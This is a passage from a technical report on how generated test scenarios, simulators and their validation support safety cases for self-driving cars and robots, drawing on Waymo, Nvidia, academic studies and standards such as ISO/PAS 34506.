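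Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours. After training, AST caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, at about two cents of cloud computing per collision, but the collisions closely resembled one another. The diffusion model caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, at about 52 cents per collision. These were more varied than AST's and, under the researchers' error model, far more probable, even though AST is the method designed to find probable failures. The truck could not have avoided four of the nine, according to the researchers' braking criterion.

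Which failures count as probable depends entirely on the error model. Warner and colleagues wrote a specification for this model instead of measuring a real sensor. It sets the typical lengthwise error at 1 m plus 2% of the distance, which they treated as the largest an acceptable sensor would have. Engineers can use the resulting probabilities to rank failures to fix, but not to estimate how often a truck on the road would have one.

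The 2,000 uneventful runs are still useful evidence because, by the 3/n rule, they put a 95% upper bound of 0.15% on the collision rate for that manoeuvre under that error model. AST's 300 runs cannot give such a bound, but they show that the rate is not zero.

### Steering learned traffic towards a collision

Hand-written disturbances can make other road users behave oddly. Another approach is to train a model on recorded traffic to learn how people move, and then choose dangerous behaviour from the movements that are plausible under the model. In the parked-van example, a model trained on recorded pedestrians might generate someone who pauses at the corner of the van and then hurries across, which the three-parameter scenario cannot represent.

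*RCG* (Real-world Crash Grounding; Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds on two such generators, CAT and SEAL. Both start with a recorded scene and use a trained model to propose 32 possible paths for one road user. CAT chooses the path that comes closest to a collision with the car under test. SEAL can also adjust the road user's behaviour during the run. According to Stoler and colleagues, both generators tend to produce unrealistically aggressive behaviour.

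RCG changes how the generator chooses a path. It keeps the six paths that come closest to the car and selects the one that most resembles known unsafe behaviour. To measure resemblance, the researchers trained a model on a large set of everyday recordings and refined it with 144 real crash scenes from surveillance video. They selected these scenes from about 1,000 videos, leaving out those with poor images, too little lead-up or an unavoidable collision.

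Among simulated drivers trained on the generated scenarios, adding RCG to CAT raised the share of test scenes completed from 36.8% to 40.4%, and adding it to SEAL raised the share from 39.8% to 42.8%. These figures are averages over seven sets of test scenes. The paper's headline improvement of 9.2% is relative, and the absolute gain is only three or four percentage points. Crash rates barely changed, and most of the gain came from drivers leaving the road less often.

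The experiment shows that the scenarios are somewhat better training material. It does not show that passing them is better evidence of safety, which would require comparing failures in the generated scenes with failures on real roads. The accelerations in SEAL's scenes became closer to those in recorded traffic when RCG selected the paths, which is some direct evidence of realism. The scenes also became easier, with drivers completing 39.1% of them instead of 33.2%. Generators of this kind suit failure claims in a safety case. The original traffic model may assign each path a probability, but selecting the dangerous paths distorts the frequencies.

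### Writing scenarios from text

Crash reports describe events that rarely appear in recorded traffic, but someone has to turn them into runnable tests. *Txt2Sce* (2025) uses a language model to extract the details from a report and produce a file in OpenSCENARIO, a standard format that specifies who moves where and what triggers each action. A language model can also invent scenarios from a general description, and Hodge and colleagues used one this way for a simulated robot.

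Language models make different mistakes from optimisers. They can write a well-formed file that describes the wrong events, and Zhou and colleagues warn that generated scenarios may be coherent as language and still break the laws of motion. *Txt2Sce* therefore checks each starting file against the format's rules, runs it in a simulator, and has three researchers review it separately with a checklist. If a report lacks critical information, the tool stops instead of filling it in.

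In the parked van example, a language model could turn a report about a child chasing a ball into a logical scenario in which the ball appears a second before the child. This method suits a coverage claim because it can add conditions missing from the list. But the number of scenarios a model writes about balls is unrelated to how often balls roll into the road.

### Rendering what the sensors would see

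Most of the experiments above give the driving software the positions of other road users directly, sometimes with added errors. These tests skip the cameras and the software that interprets their images, so they cannot reveal, for example, that a low sun hides a pedestrian. To test these parts too, developers can use a world model, a learned model that predicts how a scene will develop. It can generate video or other sensor data from a text description, recorded images or planned movements.

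Zhou and colleagues trace the approach to GAIA-1, a 2023 model that generates realistic driving video from text or sensor inputs. Genesis, from 2025, generates camera images together with lidar data, the laser distance measurements many self-driving cars use. The images and lidar data have to agree, because if the images show a child where the lidar shows empty road, a collision may only reveal a fault in the generator.

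A useful test also has to respond to what the car does. When the software brakes, the next images must show the van approaching more slowly, and the pedestrian must not change size or vanish behind it. Zhou and colleagues see early signs that the newest models could support such tests but say that broader validation is still under way. For now, world models are most useful for claims about perception failures, which engineers can check with real cameras on a track.

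### Which collisions count

All of these generators can produce tests that are physically impossible or that no car could pass. Developers deal with impossible movements by limiting parameters such as a pedestrian's running speed, by penalising improbable disturbances, or by choosing only from paths that a traffic model proposes. Even in a physically possible test, the collision can be unavoidable. If a faulty car and a faultless one would both hit the pedestrian every time, then by Bayes' rule the collision does not change the probability that the tested car has a fault.

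Engineers should still record such collisions, because they add to the harm the service causes, and a car that brakes early will hit the pedestrian more slowly than one that doesn't. But counting them as defects would make engineers look for faults that don't exist.

Different rules for sorting collisions can classify the same collision differently. When the pedestrian appears 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, the safe-distance rule discards the test because it requires 19.6 m. Warner and colleagues instead call a collision unavoidable if avoiding it would have required more than 7 m/s² of braking. Calculated from the moment the pedestrian appears, the required braking is only 5.1 m/s², so the collision counts as a failure. Allowing half a second for reaction raises the required braking to 9.6 m/s², and the collision no longer counts. A company that chose its rule after seeing the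 results could exclude most of its failures, so it should fix the rule in advance and report how many collisions the rule removed.

Corso and colleagues used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a more detailed test of blame. It calculates safe distances lengthwise and sideways, then checks whether the car responded properly once a situation became dangerous. In most of the collisions found by ordinary AST, the car had behaved properly. When the researchers rewarded only collisions that followed improper behaviour, AST found cases such as a car failing to stop for a pedestrian because of errors in its sensor readings.

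These rules cover only what the car does after the danger has begun, so a car might not be faulted under any of them for driving past a row of vans at 50 km/h. To catch that mistake, the company still needs runs that start earlier and let the software set the speed.

### Choosing a method

The table compares the methods by cost, realism, diversity and whether developers know the probability of each scenario. *Safety Concerns in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey that has not been peer reviewed, defines realism as how closely scenarios reflect real driving, and diversity as how much they vary in manoeuvres, traffic, surroundings and interactions. The entries are rough judgements because the experiments behind them used different systems and simulators.

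Developers can combine methods, for instance by using a hazard analysis to choose the parameters, a random sample to estimate frequency and an optimiser to look for faults. They should report the random and optimised results separately.

| Method | Cost | Realism | Diversity | Probability known? | Best-suited claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Cheap per test, expensive per failure if failures are rare | As good as the ranges and distributions | Wide, within the listed parameters | Yes, if the distributions come from road data | Rate |
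| Hazard analysis | Mostly experts' time | Good if the analysts know the streets | Limited by the analysts' list | No | Coverage |
| Optimisation or evolution | Often thousands of runs | Drifts to extremes without constraints | Low unless the score rewards variety | No | Failure |
| Adaptive stress testing | Training runs first, then very cheap per failure | Depends on the disturbance model | Low unless the reward includes variety | Only under the assumed disturbance model | Failure |
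| Steered traffic models | Large datasets and training | Good for ordinary movement, less certain near a crash | Moderate | No, once the generator selects for danger | Failure |
| Language models | Cheap to generate, slower to review | Needs checks on physics and meaning | Wide range of situations | No | Coverage |
| World models | Heavy computing | Convincing images, less certain physics | Wide range of appearances | No | Failure, especially in perception |

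## How vehicle and robot developers use generated scenarios

Waymo and Nvidia have explained how generated tests contribute to a decision to release vehicle software. Both combine several kinds of test, including altered recordings and synthetic scenes, and weigh the results alongside other evidence. Waymo has published the most test results, but most are for software that is now several years old.

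### Waymo's replays of fatal crashes

Waymo engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from official records and simulated what their software would have done in a driver's place. Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) covers 72 crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. The engineers left out crashes outside the service's ODD. *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, describes the starting set as a census of fatal collisions, which kept the engineers from picking only the easy ones.

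Many of the crashes involved two vehicles and were simulated twice. In one simulation, the Waymo car replaced the initiator, the driver whose mistake started the conflict. In the other, it replaced the responder, who had to react. As the initiator, the simulated car avoided all 52 crashes. As the responder, it avoided 82% of 39 crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, a human driver hit it from behind. In all 20 simulations involving a pedestrian or cyclist, the car avoided the crash or made it less severe.

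The initiator results are less impressive than they look, because if a human driver sped through a red light and the software stops at it, there is no conflict left to test. Obeying traffic lights saves lives, but an assessor can't learn from it how the car responds to someone stepping out from behind a van. The pedestrian and cyclist simulations are more relevant, but there are only 20 of them. Even if they were a random sample, 20 runs without a failure would only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 14%. The crashes also reflect the mistakes of human drivers, so they would reveal a fault like release 14's trouble with slow walkers only by luck.

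### An attentive driver as the benchmark

Avoiding a crash that killed someone can be an easy test, because a sober driver watching the road might have avoided it too. Waymo therefore built a model of such a driver, described in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), and named it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". Waymo fitted the model's response time to data from real drivers. The response time depends on how quickly a situation turns from normal to surprising, so the model reacts sooner to a pedestrian who steps straight out than to a car that drifts gradually out of its lane. The simulation then tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome. A real driver has to choose one of these without knowing the result, and Waymo accepts that no human is always as attentive as the model.

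The parked-van safety case could use such a model to define its careful driver.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) compared the Waymo car with the model in 16 conflicts from the Chandler reconstructions, with both in the responder's role. The car prevented 12 collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while the model prevented 10 and removed 84%. Kusano and colleagues had already quoted the 84% in 2022, so the results probably describe software at least that old. The difference of two collisions could easily be chance. The car also reduced the injury risk more than the model did in every event, which is more persuasive, although Waymo supplied the car, the benchmark and the simulator.

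### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo applied the same benchmark on a much larger scale before starting driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Kusano and colleagues report that the company ran more than 13,000 concrete scenarios in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to respond urgently. Of these, 48% involved a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist.

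The engineers first listed combinations of road users, road layouts and manoeuvres. They removed those outside the ODD or that could not lead to a conflict, and checked the rest against crash databases and recordings of ordinary driving. For most scenarios, test drivers then staged the encounter on a closed track, with dummies in place of pedestrians where necessary. The engineers used fully synthetic sensor data for situations too dangerous or impractical to stage, such as those involving light rail. The simulator feeds the sensor data recorded on the track to each new release, and engineers can alter the recorded speeds and positions to make an encounter more dangerous.

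The scenario set Waymo had built for suburban Chandler already included pedestrians appearing from behind parked vehicles. The new areas had 34% more street parking and more double-parked delivery trucks, so the engineers added scenarios in which a vehicle stopped in the traffic lane hides the pedestrian. In one, a person jumps from the back of a box truck.

Waymo avoids filling the test set with scenarios that are too easy or impossible for the benchmark driver model. Engineers check this by varying the model's response time and seeing whether its collision rate changes significantly. If the model does as well with slow responses as with fast ones in a group of scenarios, the engineers cannot use that group to tell good driving from bad, so they add more scenarios. The check does not use the Waymo car's own results, which makes it harder to tune the set in the car's favour.

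To pass, the car must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than the model in each of 35 groups of similar conflicts, across all vehicle conflicts, and across all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts. Good results with other cars can't make up for poor results with pedestrians. Waymo uses a faster-reacting model for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists. It also counts a collision with a child as a serious-injury event when the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5%, compared with 10% for an adult pedestrian.

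The car can pass this comparison and still hit people in the simulation. When a pedestrian appears 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h, a driver has to start braking within 0.29 seconds to stop in time. If the model can neither do that nor swerve clear, it hits the pedestrian, and the Waymo car can hit the pedestrian too and still meet the benchmark. Kusano and colleagues report that the car met the benchmark, but they do not publish collision totals for the car or the model, or the response-time settings that determine how strict the benchmark is, so readers cannot check the size of the margin.

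One comparison between releases shows how much judgement the process involves. In one set of tests with crossing pedestrians, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The engineers found that the older software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. They considered the new behaviour more cautious and did no further testing because the car still met the benchmark. Their explanation is plausible, because a car that slows down can still be in the pedestrian's path when a faster one would have passed. But they came up with it after seeing the result, so an assessor should ask to see the individual runs.

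Waymo also compared the set with events from road testing. When test drivers had taken control, engineers simulated what the software would have done if they hadn't. They reviewed 419 simulated collisions in which the car was the responder and found that 106 (25%) matched no scenario in the set. Of these, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unusual ways. Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, but it would need a new batch of events to find out how many gaps remained.

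Using a fixed set of scenarios lets Waymo compare one release with the next. Developers can also test individual software changes on these scenarios, which helps them catch mistakes early. But if they keep adjusting the software until it passes the same scenarios, it may do better on those than on new ones.

These tests support a pass claim and part of a coverage claim, but they leave out sensor failures, conflicts that the car itself starts, and what happens after the initial conflict, such as a following driver hitting the car after it brakes. To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on a track with the same software.

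The tests do not support a claim about collision rates, because Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road. It estimates rates with "simulated deployments", in which new software drives through recordings of earlier trips. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company compares the resulting collision rates with human benchmarks.

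### Waymo's current release process and world model

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before it updates safety-relevant software, enters a new area or adopts a new vehicle. A steering committee and a safety board must confirm that the remaining risk is within targets set in advance. The company then uses the results in its wider safety case.

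Favaro, Schnelle and colleagues (2025) published the criteria in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*. In the journal version, Favaro (2026) cautions that the criteria depend on good safety management and on a company's culture and procedures, so another developer cannot simply copy the list. Waymo's announcement gives neither the values of the risk targets nor the results for any release. TÜV SÜD, the testing company that Waymo (2025) names as the auditor of its safety case programme, did not test how the car drives.

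AI is now used in most of this process. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that controls the car, a Simulator that creates situations and a Critic that evaluates the driving. When the Critic flags poor driving on the road, Waymo generates better alternatives and uses them to train the Driver. It then tests the new version in the Simulator, and the Critic checks whether the problem is fixed. Waymo releases the new version only after a safety review.

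All three systems derive from the same underlying model, which creates a problem for a safety case. If that model has learned that people near parked vans are always standing, the Driver might miss a crouching child, the Simulator might never generate one, and the Critic might find nothing wrong. The company would see 20,000 passes whether or not its car had the fault.

Waymo has some protection against this. Separate software in the car checks each planned path, and engineers continue to compare the tests with real driving. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace the experience its cars gain when they drive without a human. But it doesn't report how often the three systems make the same mistake, which an outside assessor would need to know.

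In February 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a world model that can generate much stranger situations. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. Waymo's version produces matching camera and lidar data, including for things its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex.

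Engineers can control the generated scene by changing the road layout, the other road users and how the car drives, and by describing the weather or time of day in writing. For the parked-van scenario, they could take a recording of an ordinary street, add the van and the pedestrian, and change the time to dusk. They could then let the driving software choose its speed from the start of the street. This would test how the software handles low sun and whether it slows down beside parked vehicles, two things the three-parameter generator leaves out.

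Such a test is useful only if the generated sunset affects the simulated cameras as a real one would affect the car's cameras. Waymo shows many sample videos but publishes no measurements of their accuracy, and it does not say how much it relies on generated scenes in release decisions. It may have no real recordings to compare with the rarest scenes.

In August 2026, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*). He was warning about competitors that rely on a single AI system to drive, but a learned simulator can also hallucinate.

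### Nvidia's Halos framework and other companies

Nvidia, which sells computing hardware and simulation tools to vehicle makers, has published a general plan for producing safety evidence, *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*. In it, Topan, Anand and colleagues start with a required failure rate and calculate how much testing it needs. In one example, a car crosses intersections by itself while a driver supervises. For every 20,000 hours of operation, it may have at most one conflict that people could not generally control.

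By the 3/n rule, it takes about 60,000 hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one per 20,000 hours. The recordings have to reflect where customers will drive, so extra motorway miles cannot make up for missing city intersections. Engineers can then simulate only the intersection crossings from those recordings, which greatly reduces the work.

For rarer situations, Nvidia prefers altering recordings to inventing whole scenes. Its software reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions. Engineers can then change the car's approach speed, shift the timing of another road user or add a vehicle that blocks the view, such as a parked van.

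Topan and colleagues use the original recordings to support the failure rate, and the altered ones to make sure the tests include rare but foreseeable events. A company has to keep the two separate in its statistics, even if it runs both through the same simulator.

Meeting the intersection target also would not show that deaths are rare enough. Topan and colleagues suggest that a vehicle should cause a death no more than once in 10 million to 100 million hours. One conflict per 20,000 hours is at least 500 times as frequent, so the company would also have to show that no more than one conflict in 500 would be fatal. Showing directly that the vehicle meets the fatality target would take at least 30 million hours without a death.

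Programs search the simulation logs for failures, and Nvidia sets them to flag too many events rather than too few. People then review the flagged events to remove false alarms. They don't see the failures the programs missed, so the safety case has to include an estimate of how many were missed.

A low overall failure rate may also hide a danger to one group. Topan and colleagues cite Koopman's example of a vehicle that is safer than human drivers overall but has most of its accidents with pedestrians in high-visibility vests. For the same reason, the taxi company would need to report its parked-van results separately for children and adults.

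Nvidia has published its method and some illustrative targets, but the framework includes no measured failure rate for any vehicle. The company has released 1,700 hours of labelled driving data, under 3% of the amount in its intersection example. The testing company TÜV Rheinland assessed Nvidia's safety planning and test strategy for a driverless system. This assessment is evidence about the plan, so customers still need results for their own vehicles.

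*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) cites a safety case framework that Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, published in 2023. Outsiders can check such a framework for missing claims, but they need the test results to judge whether the claims are true. Torc Robotics supported Warner and colleagues' search for failures in its truck-planning software. The published study described actual failures but not how Torc decides whether a release is safe.

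### A language model that designs obstacle courses

In the experiment by Hodge and colleagues, the simulated robot had to visit the numbered tiles around its circular room in ascending order. It sensed obstacles with seven lidar beams, none of which pointed backwards. It learned to navigate by trial and error among five fixed obstacles and five randomly placed ones, all the same size. The researchers then tested it with the same fixed obstacles plus one to ten others, up to three times as large.

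Two language models running on a laptop generated the test layouts:

1. The first model, Qwen, reads descriptions of the room, the robot and the rules, then writes four layouts.
2. The second, Nemotron, criticises each layout, and Qwen revises it. The researchers used two models because Qwen was too inclined to approve its own work.
3. Ordinary software checks the format, and the simulator runs each layout 50 times, since the robot's choices are partly random.
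4. If the robot completes 45 or fewer of the 50 runs, has more than 24 collisions in total or visits less than 75% of the tiles on average, Qwen writes a similar layout. Otherwise it has to write one unlike its recent layouts.

Hodge and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of random layout. Each method produced 512 layouts, which gave 25,600 runs. The robot completed 82.0% of runs in random layouts with one to ten added obstacles, and 79.6% in those with at least five. They report fewer successful runs and more collisions in the language model's layouts, but do not give the success rate for these layouts in the text.

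The language model tended to use the maximum of ten obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random layouts had about half as many tiles on average, so the comparison doesn't show that the model is good at finding difficult arrangements. If each additional tile lowers the chance of success by the same proportion, a robot that completes 82% of the random layouts would complete about two-thirds of random layouts with 20 tiles. A fairer test would compare the language model's layouts with random ones that also had ten obstacles and 20 tiles.

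The number of tiles may also explain why the robot earned more reward in a typical run on the language model's layouts, even though it failed more often on them. Hodge and colleagues suggest that Qwen's variations on difficult layouts were sometimes easier than the originals. But the robot gains one point for every correct tile, so it can earn almost 20 points in a layout with 20 tiles and only about ten in an average random one. In the layout with the highest reward, it scored 19.6, almost exactly 20 points minus the small penalty for each step.

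Low rewards are also hard to interpret. The robot averaged −40.2 points per run in one layout, even though the researchers recorded only six collisions in 50 runs. A single one-point penalty for each collision could not produce that score. The robot may have kept losing points while it pushed against an obstacle. Collisions and unfinished runs are therefore better evidence for a safety case than the reward.

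The study did find specific weaknesses. In one layout with obstacles crowded around the starting point, the robot had 144 collisions in 50 runs and failed to finish seven of them. A revised version, meant to leave a clear way out, reduced the collisions to 89 but increased the unfinished runs to 22. Hodge and colleagues also saw a boxed-in robot either push an obstacle aside or keep trying until time ran out. Engineers can reproduce these layouts and use them to improve the robot's training.

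Some layouts contained more than the ten added obstacles the instructions allowed, and the software that checked the format did not catch this. A developer would have to remove the runs with those layouts before using the results to judge the robot within its operational design domain (ODD).

The random layouts spread the obstacles more evenly around the room. The language model placed many of them along eight main directions and arranged them in walls, arcs and similar patterns. Hodge and colleagues recommend using random layouts for broad testing and the language model for extra difficult cases.

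### Testing robots in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tested policies for robots that handle objects. A policy is the trained model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The team adapted Veo, Google's video-generation model, to predict what the robot's cameras would see after each movement, so that the policy could act inside the generated video. The team also edited the starting images to add unfamiliar objects, distractions and backgrounds.

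The team compared the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of the policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. The simulator predicted which versions would perform better in both ordinary and altered scenes. The team also used it to search for unsafe behaviour.

A correct ranking helps developers choose between versions, but a safety case usually needs more than that. A simulator that doubled every policy's real failure rate would still rank the policies correctly. To support a claim about failure rates, the developer has to show that the simulated and real rates agree.

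### Why robots are harder to test

A self-driving taxi does one job in many situations, and a collision is nearly always a bad result. A household robot might fold towels in the morning and carry a hot pan in the evening. Each job has its own hazards, so testers need separate parameters and pass criteria for each. Waymo could build its benchmark from recordings of people driving, but a robot maker would need similar data on how a careful person does each household job.

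Physical contact also makes robots harder to simulate. A driving simulator mainly has to be accurate up to a collision, including the speed and angle of impact, but a robot has to touch things to do its work. Whether a wet glass slips from its gripper depends on friction and force, which a camera cannot measure directly, and generated video can look convincing while getting both wrong. Navigation is easier to test. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work in which even a crude simulator revealed bugs in a robot's navigation software.

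Robot developers also have much less information about how often hazardous situations occur. Waymo can consult national crash databases, studies of everyday driving and recordings from its own fleet. A company with a new household robot has no comparable record of how often a child reaches under a moving arm. Similarly, the 82% success rate in the York experiment does not predict how often a robot would succeed in a real warehouse, because the researchers chose how to distribute the obstacles.

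A developer can make the problem smaller by limiting the robot to one job in one kind of building. In a warehouse, for example, the operator could record how often people step into the robot's path, and at what distance. The developer could then generate tests that match those frequencies, as the taxi company would for pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans.

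## Showing that the simulator is good enough

All these developers depend on simulators, whose results can be wrong in two ways. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, describes false alarms, where a system fails in simulation but would pass in reality, and false confidence, where it passes in simulation but would fail in reality. False alarms waste engineers' time, but engineers will probably discover them because they investigate failures. They rarely investigate passes, so a fault can stay in the car until it encounters a similar situation on the road.

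Simulator credibility means documented grounds for trusting a simulator's results for a specific use. A simulator that gives the driving software every pedestrian's exact position can be credible for testing the brakes but not for testing perception. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, found that engineers also judge a simulator's fidelity by what it is used for.

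### The Joint Research Centre's guidance

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published voluntary guidance for manufacturers seeking EU approval, edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024), *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*. For the parked-van tests, its steps come to roughly this:

1. **State the use.** The company writes down which claim the simulated runs will support, and whether they will replace track tests or add to them. It needs more evidence if the decision depends heavily on the simulator or if an error could kill someone.
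2. **Control the versions.** Each release of the simulator has a record of its intended use, assumptions, input data and known limits. The people who run it need suitable training.
3. **Verify the software.** Engineers check that the code does what its designers intended, for example by comparing its results with problems they can solve by hand.
4. **Test the sensitivity.** They vary the inputs slightly to find out which ones affect the result most.
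5. **Validate the parts.** They compare the vehicle model and each sensor model with measurements of the real thing.
6. **Validate the whole.** They compare complete simulated runs with real ones, using different runs from those they used to tune the simulator.
7. **State the limits and rate the evidence.** They record the conditions in which they made the comparisons and how far the intended use goes beyond them.

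Verification can reveal faults that even perfect images and physics would not fix. For example, *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) reports that the controller in Bench2Drive, a widely used set of 220 simulated driving routes, steers towards a target point by itself and overrules the driving model under test.

Engineers can do a sensitivity test for the parked van on paper. When a pedestrian appears 12 m ahead at 30 km/h, the simulated car starts braking after half a second and stops 2.9 m short of the pedestrian. The real car would hit the pedestrian if it took more than 0.84 seconds to start braking. If it reacted as fast as the simulated car, its brakes would have to be more than a third weaker to cause a collision. An extra third of a second of delay is plausible when a van half hides the pedestrian, so the company should put most of its effort into validating the sensors.

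The simplest sensor models give the driving software a list of objects taken directly from the simulated world. More detailed ones add missed and false detections, and the most detailed reproduce the physics of light or radar. Ciuffo and colleagues call for the most detailed kind wherever perception is critical. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving & Crash Avoidance Virtual Testing* (2025), a protocol for consumer safety ratings, is less demanding. A draft let simulations assume perfect perception if the sensors had the correct position, range and field of view. That is reasonable for testing how a car brakes for something it has already detected. But if the taxi company did the same, someone would have set the half-second delay by hand, so 20,000 passes would be no evidence for it.

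For the other road users, the company would compare simulated walking speeds and hesitations with recordings from the city.

The guidance suggests validating the whole simulator in three stages. Engineers first move the simulated car along a path recorded on the track and compare the simulated sensor data with the real data. They then compare what the perception software detects in the two sets of data. Finally, they let the driving software control the simulated car and compare the complete simulated and real runs. If only the last comparison shows a difference, the cause is probably in the vehicle model or the timing.

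A common measure of the difference is the root mean square error,

RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (sᵢ − rᵢ)²]

where sᵢ and rᵢ are, for example, the simulated and real speeds at the same moment, and N is the number of moments. The guidance also lists correlation, which is easy to misread. If the real brakes always produced 5 m/s² when the simulated ones produced 7, the two would correlate perfectly, but from 40 km/h the real car would need another 3.5 m to stop.

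Another option is a significance test that assumes the simulator is accurate and looks for evidence against that assumption. With only three track runs, such a test will often miss even a large error, so a company can improve its chance of passing by collecting less data. The company should instead report the size of the error with a confidence interval.

The company can then use the measured error as a safety margin. If the real car detected pedestrians up to 0.3 seconds later than the simulated one, it could travel another 2.5 m at 30 km/h before braking. Any simulated pass at that speed with less than 2.5 m to spare is unresolved. A wider margin reduces false passes but causes more false alarms, and Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting both.

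The guidance includes a NASA scale for rating the evidence, from 0 (no or insufficient evidence) to 4. An assessor can use the ratings to see, for example, that a company has good brake data but poor version records. The assessor cannot use them to calculate the probability that a simulated pass is false. Ciuffo and colleagues consider it practically impossible to set error thresholds that suit every simulator, so the manufacturer has to justify its target and agree on it with the authority.

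The comparisons also go out of date. If the company replaces the simulated camera, its brake measurements remain valid, but it has to repeat the detection tests. A new release of the driving software can also make comparisons out of date, even if the simulator hasn't changed, because the new software may react to details in the simulated images that the old software ignored. Lambertenghi and colleagues want methods for working out which comparisons a change affects, so that companies don't have to repeat them all or assume that they all still hold.

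### What ISO/PAS 34506 assesses

ISO/PAS 34506, published on October 7, 2026 (ISO, 2026), is the first international standard for qualifying the virtual test environments used to evaluate automated driving systems. According to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*, it covers the simulator's performance, the process used to develop it, and how people use it. For the taxi company, these would presumably mean how well simulated runs match runs on the track, how engineers build and change the simulator, and whether testers use it only in the conditions in which it has been validated.

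The standard covers both open-loop tests, in which the software processes fixed inputs, and closed-loop tests, in which its actions change what happens next. It does not cover individual sensor or vehicle models, so the company still needs separate evidence for its simulated camera. It also does not assess how well the ADS drives, so a simulator can be qualified even if the ADS collides repeatedly in its tests.

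Companies can use the standard to support an application under UN Regulation No. 185, which has its own requirements. Wayve, a developer that contributed to the standard, hopes it will expand to cover the latest simulation methods. UNECE's *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, a report on a May 2026 workshop about virtual testing in vehicle approval, lists uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels among the matters that still need agreement.

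### Counting false passes

The most direct check is to run the same scenarios in simulation and on a track, then count how often the verdicts differ. Suppose the company draws 100 of its parked-van scenarios at random and gets these results:

| | Pass on track | Fail on track | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass in simulation** | 87 | 3 | 90 |
| **Fail in simulation** | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The simulator and track verdicts agree in 93 of the 100 scenarios, but the simulator missed three of the car's nine failures on the track. The false-pass rate, the share of simulated passes that fail on the track, is 3 out of 90, or 3.3%.

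The true rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which three or fewer false passes in 90 would happen only 5% of the time:

Σ C(90, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁹⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0 to 3.

The solution is p ≈ 8.4%. If the car passed all 20,000 scenarios in simulation, it might still fail about 670 of them on the track, and the data would not rule out as many as 1,680. The simulated passes alone therefore cannot support a claim that the car fails in fewer than one in a thousand such situations.

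The company could correct the simulator until it reproduced the three missed failures. It would then need new track runs to measure the false-pass rate, because it would have used the old ones for tuning.

Even perfect agreement between simulation and track tests would leave a large uncertainty. If a car passed all of the roughly 70 scenarios that Waymo repeats on a track, both in simulation and on the track, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 4% on the share of simulated passes that would fail on the track. To lower that bound to 0.1%, a company would need about 3,000 simulated passes, all repeated successfully on the track.

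*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) shows how much work physical testing takes. The researchers tested Baidu's Apollo software in a real car, with a dummy that hesitated while crossing the road. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 3,000 runs would take 120 working days.

Researchers ran five scenarios that had been safe in simulation a total of 15 times on the track. In one unsafe run, the car came within 1.9 m of the dummy, measured between their centres, compared with 5.9 m in simulation. One unsafe run in 15 is a false-pass rate of 6.7%, with an upper bound of about 28%. Of eight track runs of two scenarios that had been unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe, including one collision. The closest distance also varied from 3.4 m to 14.4 m across five track runs of one scenario, so a single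 run is not enough to establish what the car would do.

### Measured gaps in driving simulators

Few studies count false passes. Of the 235 studies in the review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) did compare verdicts, using a small vehicle on indoor tracks. It tested two driving systems, one based on lidar and the other on a camera. Besides ordinary simulation, it used a real vehicle with simulated sensor data, and mixed reality, in which software adds simulated objects to the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a crash or with the vehicle leaving the track.

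| System and track | Real | Simulation | Real vehicle, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

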